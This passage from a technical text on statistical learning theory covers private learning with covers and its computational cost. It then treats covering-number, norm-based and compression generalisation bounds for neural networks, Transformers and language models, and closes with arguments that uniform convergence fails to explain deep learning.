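Some classes of distributions are easy to learn although they have no finite cover. For example, on the order of 1/α² samples are enough to estimate, to within α, a normal distribution on the line with arbitrary mean and variance, but this class contains infinitely many distributions that are far apart. Under pure privacy, however, the number of samples must grow with the logarithm of the packing number, by an argument like the one for thresholds. The cover then gives the right sample size up to constant factors in the accuracy.

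Bun and colleagues also apply the method to classification. If the inputs come, at least approximately, from a family of distributions with a small cover, private learning needs about as many examples as ordinary learning.

### The cost of searching

The main objection to these algorithms is their running time. If they test the members of the cover one by one, the time is proportional to the size of the cover, while the sample size depends only on its logarithm. For intervals, the construction from unlabelled inputs gave about 2.5 million representatives at a radius of 0.05, and a computer can test them all on 14,728 labelled examples, which takes about 36 billion evaluations. For a class of VC dimension 10, the same construction gives a bound of about 10³⁴ representatives. About 66,000 labelled examples are enough to choose among that many at α = 0.1, but no computer could test them all.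 Even the smallest possible cover might be too large to test, since Haussler's bound for it is about 7 × 10²¹.

Searching a finite cover can be slow. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues note that their general learner may not run in polynomial time, and Bun and colleagues note that any general method for choosing among N distributions takes time at least proportional to N. The algorithm for many labels keeps a weight for every function in its finite cover.

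A fast general reduction from agnostic to realisable learning would imply P = NP, because finding a half-space that fits clean labels is easy but finding a nearly best half-space for arbitrary labels is NP-hard. Even if the learner may return rules outside the class, a fast general reduction would contradict the widely used assumption that learning parities from noisy labels is hard.

A cover can ignore structure that makes a class easy to learn. Parities are an example. A parity function outputs whether the number of 1s in some chosen subset of K input bits is odd. Under uniform inputs, any two of the 2^K parities disagree on exactly half of the inputs, so for every radius below 1/2 the smallest internal cover is the whole class. At K = 100 that cover has about 10³⁰ members, but clean labels give linear equations for the chosen subset, which Gaussian elimination solves in about a million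 steps. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues give a fast private learner for parities that runs an ordinary learner on a random part of the sample and occasionally refuses to answer. It uses about 1/λ times as many examples as the ordinary learner, where λ is the privacy parameter.

In some problems, the cover itself has a structure that an algorithm can exploit. Ullah, Menart and colleagues (2024), in *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization*, study linear predictors with a convex Lipschitz loss and a bounded parameter vector. Without public data, the excess risk of a private learner must grow with the number of parameters. The public inputs, however, identify a subspace of much lower dimension that serves as a cover for the full parameter space. The algorithm projects the private inputs onto this subspace and runs a fast private optimiser there, so it never lists the members of a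 cover. With n private examples and about nλ public inputs, up to logarithmic factors, the excess risk is of order

1/√n + 1/√(nλ),

whatever the number of parameters. More public inputs cannot improve this rate, and fewer make it worse.

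## Covers of neural networks and what their bounds are worth

A cover of a class of large neural networks has too many members for any algorithm to test one by one. The cover can still help prove an error bound for a network trained in the usual way, but the bound is useful only if it is lower than the error of random guessing.

### Rounding the weights

A simple network passes its input through K layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix and then applies a fixed function to every entry. This function is usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and has Lipschitz constant 1. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so the spectral norm of a ReLU layer's weight matrix bounds the layer's Lipschitz constant.

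Suppose that inputs have length at most 1 and every matrix has spectral norm at most s. Change the matrix of layer i by a matrix of spectral norm η. The earlier layers have stretched the input to a length of at most s^(i−1), so the output of layer i moves by at most ηs^(i−1). The later layers can stretch this error by a factor of s^(K−i). The final output therefore moves by at most ηs^(K−1), whichever layer we change. Changing all K layers moves it by at most

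Kηs^(K−1),

apart from a tiny correction, since the changed matrices may have norms slightly above s.

For example, ten layers that each multiply a number by 2 turn 1 into 1,024. Raising each factor from 2 to 2.01 changes the output to about 1,076. Raising each factor from 1 to 1.01 changes the output from 1 to about 1.105.

Now let every matrix be W by W with entries between −1 and 1, so that the network has p = KW² weights. Rounding each weight by at most r changes a matrix by at most rW in spectral norm. To keep the output error below ε, we need r = ε/(KWs^(K−1)), which takes about 1/r grid values per weight. The rounded networks then form a sup cover of the outputs, and the logarithm of its size is about

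p ln( KWs^(K−1)/ε ).

The Lipschitz constants multiply across layers, but their product adds only (K − 1) ln s per weight to the logarithm of the cover's size. With ten layers of width 100 and ε = 0.1, that logarithm is about 0.92 million for s = 1 and 1.54 million for s = 2.

Similar covers exist for Transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers compute weighted averages of their inputs, and the softmax function supplies the weights. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) bounds the sensitivity of softmax by a constant that does not depend on the number or size of its arguments, and then follows parameter changes through the network block by block. For one class of Transformers, *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) bounds the metric entropy by

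p ln( 1,224,256 P⁴D²²M²⁶/ε ),

where P is the length of the input sequence, D the dimension of the vectors that represent its elements, and M the largest allowed parameter. Despite the high powers, this is only about 73 per parameter when P = 16, D = 8, M = 1 and ε = 0.1.

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) compares a class of Transformers with the class of all maps from T tokens (words or parts of words) to a probability distribution over the next one. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the metric entropy of the class of all maps is V^T times that of the set of distributions over the next token. For V = 50,000 and T = 3, this factor is about 10¹⁴. The paper's bound for Transformers grows only linearly with V and does not depend on the length of the document.

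### Finite precision

Computers already round the weights, so there are only N = 2^(32,000,000) networks with a million 32-bit weights, and ln N is about 22.2 million. With the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the deviation term √(ln N/(2n)) is about 13.6, which is too large to give a useful bound on an error between 0 and 1. One-bit weights would reduce it only to 2.4. With 32-bit weights, a deviation of 0.1 requires 1.1 billion examples.

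A better count of the same networks would not help much, because standard networks can fit randomly labelled training images, as Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) point out that an analysis that counts labellings cannot distinguish a class that can produce every labelling of the sample from the class of all functions. Their bound uses the size of the weights and the network's confidence in its answers.

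### Covers that depend on weight norms

The margin of an example is the network's score for the right label minus its highest score for any other label. Bartlett and colleagues use the ramp loss, which penalises every margin below γ and changes only slightly when the scores change slightly.

They cover one layer at a time. Let the rows of a matrix X be the n vectors that enter a layer, and let A be its weight matrix. For each unit in the layer, take the length of its vector of incoming weights, and let a be a bound on the sum of these lengths. The product XA is then a weighted average of 2W² simple matrices, each of length at most a‖X‖, where the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If we draw k of these simple matrices at random according to the weights, the root-mean-square distance of their plain average from XA is at most a‖X‖/√k. Some choice of k matrices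 must therefore be at least that close. There are at most (2W²)^k choices, so

ln N(ε) ≤ (a‖X‖/ε)² ln(2W²),

with the first factor rounded up to a whole number. The width appears only in the logarithm. If a‖X‖/ε = 10 and W = 1,000, the bound is about 1,450. Rounding the million weights to just two values each would give 693,000.

Errors then pass from layer to layer as before. If layer i has spectral norm at most s_i and its weight lengths add up to at most a_i, the cover of the whole network satisfies

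ln N(ε) ≤ (‖X‖²/ε²) ln(2W²) · (s₁s₂⋯s_K)² · ( Σ (a_i/s_i)^(2/3) )³.

This bound is not multiplied by the number of weights, but the product of the spectral norms is now outside the logarithm. For ten layers with s = 2, the square of that product is about a million.

Dudley's integral turns the cover into a guarantee. Write R for the product of the spectral norms times (Σ (a_i/s_i)^(2/3))^(3/2). With probability at least 1 − δ, every network's true error is at most the fraction of training examples with margin γ or less, plus a term of order

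‖X‖R ln W/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

up to further logarithms. Since ‖X‖ grows like √n, the first part shrinks like 1/√n as long as R/γ stays constant. Bartlett and colleagues also show that if the only restriction on a class of ReLU networks is a bound on the product of their spectral norms, its Rademacher complexity grows at least in proportion to that product.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used their bound to compare learning problems rather than to certify an error rate. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, with both true and random labels. The product of the spectral norms correlated closely with the gap between training and test error, but it kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth. By the same measure, MNIST was easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, a separate set of photographs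 in 100 categories, was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

### Norm-based bounds on trained networks

These bounds are far too loose to be useful as numerical guarantees. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) evaluated a norm-based bound from 2023 on trained networks. For a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10, the bound was 3.8 × 10²¹ percent. For a small network with a test error of 0.5% on MNIST, it was 3.1 × 10⁸ percent. Bazinet and colleagues attribute the looseness to training with cross-entropy, the log loss of the predicted class probabilities, which increases the weight norms.

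More data can make such bounds worse. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes n, updating the weights after each example. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one grew at least as fast as n^0.68, because the weight norms grew with n. With larger batches, the bounds scaled better with n.

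For Transformers, earlier norm-based covers contain a factor C^K, where K is the number of layers and C limits how much one layer can amplify an error. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, split each weight matrix into a low-rank part with the large singular values and a remainder with the small ones. They cover the low-rank part roughly by counting its free parameters and the remainder by its norm, and the split can depend on the trained weights. When only the spectral norms are known, the leading term of their bound on the generalisation gap for width W and n examples is W√(K/n), compared with C^K K^(3/2) W/√n for an earlier bound, up to constants and logarithms. With width 768, twelve layers and C = 2, their term falls below 1 at about 7 million examples and the earlier one at about 1.7 × 10¹⁶.

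The smaller number is KW², the total number of weights, counting one matrix per layer, so the improved bound is again a parameter count. On BERT Miniatures, a family of small published language models, the rank-based description was the best choice for every matrix. Sakai and Imaizumi expect the absolute values of their bounds to be vacuous for models of this size.

*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) derives an excess risk bound of order 1/n from rank-based and norm-based covers, but the faster rate helps only once n exceeds the complexity term in the numerator. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the failure of many existing bounds to complexity measures for the whole class, which often grow exponentially with depth or layer norms, and develops bounds that depend on the individual trained network.

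PAC-Bayes bounds, which replace the finite cover with a probability distribution over networks, can have the same weakness. In *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026), a PAC-Bayes bound on the weights is 288% for an MNIST network with 390,410 parameters and 947% for one with 4.2 million. The networks' test errors are 1.02% and 0.82%. The paper's alternative, which works with the data instead of the weights, gives bounds of 9.4% and 8.8%.

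### Compression bounds

The finite-class guarantee charges every network for the size of the whole class. A compression bound charges each network only for the length of its own description. Before seeing the data, fix a code that describes each network h in some finite list with L(h) bits, such that no description is the beginning of another. The code lengths then satisfy the Kraft inequality, so we can give h the share δ2^(−L(h)) of the failure probability, as with penalised covers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the list satisfies

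R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n) ).

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a deviation of at most 0.1 allows 1,727 bits for describing the network, enough for 53 weights at 32 bits each.

A much larger network can have such a short description if the code uses information fixed in advance, such as the architecture and the random starting weights. A common method is to fix random directions in weight space and train only the distances moved along them. Given the starting weights and directions, a short list of numbers then describes the trained network, and we can round and compress these numbers further.

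On MNIST, Wenda Zhou and colleagues obtained a bound of about 46% on the test error in 2019 by removing weights and rounding the rest. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues reduced it to 11.6% in 2022 by training along random directions. Both groups used an architecture with a test error of about 1%. Bazinet and colleagues reached 2.45% in 2026. They first trained the network on a fifth of the training data, so that the result could be treated as known, and then encoded the subsequent changes in about 40 bytes.

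On CIFAR-10, pretraining on half the data and using a description of about 30 bytes gave a bound of 20.15%. Even after an extensive search, the best bound came from a short description that improved the pretrained network little, if at all. The guarantee is therefore close to an ordinary test of the pretrained network on the remaining examples.

### From the compressed network to the original

A compression bound applies only to the compressed network. By the distance-error bound for classifiers, adding the probability that the two networks disagree gives a bound for the original. We can estimate this probability from unlabelled inputs, provided neither network was trained on them. Bazinet and colleagues set aside 20% of the data for this. On MNIST the error bound rises from 2.45% for the compressed network to 3.45% for the original, and on CIFAR-10 from 20.15% to 35.06%.

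On CIFAR-10, most of the increase in the bound from the compressed network to the original is unavoidable, because the original is more accurate. Their test errors are 14.95% and 5.84%, so they must disagree on at least about 9% of inputs. Even if we knew the disagreement exactly, the bound for the original could not be much below 29%.

A separately trained network can replace the compressed version as the stand-in. Bazinet and colleagues obtained their best results by training a second network of the same architecture on a random part of the data, then adding its error on the rest to its rate of disagreement with the original. This gave error bounds of 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10.

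Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, train an additional network on four fifths of the data and use the remaining fifth to test a nearest-neighbour classifier built on that network's last hidden layer. Their bound is the sum of three terms: the error of this classifier, its disagreement with the additional network, and the disagreement between that network and the one trained on all the data. They repeat this for each fifth and keep the best result. Their proof does not use covering numbers.

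The table compares bounds on CIFAR-10. Random guessing has an error of 90%.

| Year | Type of bound | Network | Test error | Bound | Network covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Description length | Convolutional network | not reported | 58.2% | Compressed |
| 2026 | Weight norms | ResNet-18 | 5.84% | 3.8 × 10²¹ % | Original |
| 2026 | Description length after pretraining | ResNet-18 | 14.95% | 20.15% | Compressed |
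| 2026 | The same plus disagreement | ResNet-18 | 5.84% | 35.06% | Original |
| 2026 | Random subset plus disagreement | ResNet-18 | 5.84% | 17.36% | Original |
| 2026 | Nearest neighbours plus disagreements | ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 13.0% | Original |
| 2026 | Nearest neighbours plus disagreements | Small vision Transformer | 12.3% | 31.9% | Original |

The best bounds for original networks in the table come from held-out data rather than from a count of hypotheses. A labelled test set gives a much tighter bound still. For a network with a 4.7% error on 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true error by 5.9% with probability 95%. A compression bound is practical because it needs no separate test set, and it is of theoretical interest because it relates a network's error to the length of its description.

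### Language models

For language models, the loss is usually the log loss on the next token. A bound is vacuous if it exceeds the loss of guessing uniformly from the vocabulary.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first bounds below this baseline, for models with more than 800 million parameters. It combined training along random directions with low-rank changes to the weight matrices and treated documents as independent examples. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) noted that the earlier paper's compressed models produced ungrammatical text. It counted tokens instead of documents, which made n much larger, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

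Because tokens in a text are not independent, the token-level guarantee bounds only the expected loss on a newly drawn next token, averaged over the contexts in the training text. It does not directly bound the loss on new documents.

The amount of training text usually grows with the size of the model. With 20 tokens per parameter and 8 bits per parameter, the model's description takes 0.4 bits per token at every size, so this part of the bound does not improve with scale. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) attributes the improvement to two other quantities that fall as models grow: the variance of the loss per token and the drop in performance from rounding the weights.

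*Requential Coding* (2026) compresses models using self-generated training data. For models trained on 2 billion tokens of web text, its bounds fall from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per token (log loss with the natural logarithm) as the parameter count grows from 1.7 million to 247 million. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the certified gap at 247 million parameters is 0.26 nats. For models trained in the usual way, with their weights rounded afterwards, the bounds diverge as the models grow.

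A bound can also count the features a model uses instead of its weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) does this with a sparse dictionary of features. For the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. A loss of 14.84 bits corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of about one in 29,000, compared with one in 50,000 for uniform guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits and uniform guessing gives 17.97. Both bounds use 200,000 calibration examples. With 32,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than uniform guessing.

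### Networks for which uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that tightening the constants would not solve the problem. They construct learning problems in which a trained classifier has almost no error but every two-sided uniform convergence bound is close to 1. This holds even if the class contains only the classifiers that the algorithm produces.

In their simplest example, an input has two parts. The first part is 2yu, where y is the label, −1 or 1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second part is noise, with D independent normal coordinates of variance 32/D. The classifier is linear, and its weights start at zero. One gradient step sets the weights to the sum of y times the input over the n training examples. The first part of the weight vector becomes 2nu, and the second part becomes v, a sum of noise vectors.

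On a fresh input, the first part adds 4y to the score, and v adds noise with mean zero and standard deviation about 32√(n/D). If D = 1,024n, the standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier errs only when the noise exceeds 4 in the wrong direction, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

The training inputs, by contrast, have margins of about 4 + 32 = 36, because v contains their own noise. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input gives a second sample with margins of about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example in it wrong.

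The normal distribution is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a set of samples of probability δ, but it must hold for every remaining sample and every remaining classifier. At δ = 0.05, for at least 90% of samples, both the sample and its reversed version remain. For such a pair, the classifier learned from the original has a true error near 0 but an empirical error of 1 on the reversed sample, so the bound must be almost 1. A standard norm-based bound fails in the same way. The length of the weight vector grows like 6√n, and the bound is about 1.9 at every sample size.

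In terms of covers, this resembles Kulkarni's class of finite sets. The classifier that ignores the noise coordinates disagrees with a typical learned classifier on about 3 in 100,000 fresh inputs, so it alone covers nearly all of them at a tiny radius. But each learned classifier is far from it on its own reversed sample, and uniform convergence has to account for those samples too.

This also suggests that we can get around the problem by bounding the error of the simple classifier and adding its disagreement with the learned one on fresh inputs. In a related reply in 2020, Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy bounded the risk of such learned classifiers through surrogates from a class with uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter had noted that the simple classifier has good bounds, but objected that these do not fully explain why the learned one generalises.

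Another reply is to require uniform convergence only over hypotheses that fit the sample perfectly. Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro showed in 2020 that, for a noisy linear regression problem, this weaker form can explain good performance where the two-sided version fails. The reversed sample in the example above would then be no obstacle, because the learned classifier does not fit it. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to one-sided bounds, but they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided.

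Nagarajan and Kolter also tested a neural network. Its inputs lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.1, and the task is to identify which sphere an input lies on. A network with 100,000 hidden units learned this from n examples, for n between 4,000 and 65,000, and its test error fell like 1/√n. They then moved each training input to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every point in this new sample, although the sample has the same distribution as the training sample. They conjecture that large networks generally learn a simple overall boundary with many small distortions near the training data. Compression may produce good bounds because it removes these distortions.

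Their results do not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats this limitation. The results also do not contradict the theorem that learning under every distribution requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem concerns whether a class is learnable at all, while the examples concern one algorithm on one distribution.
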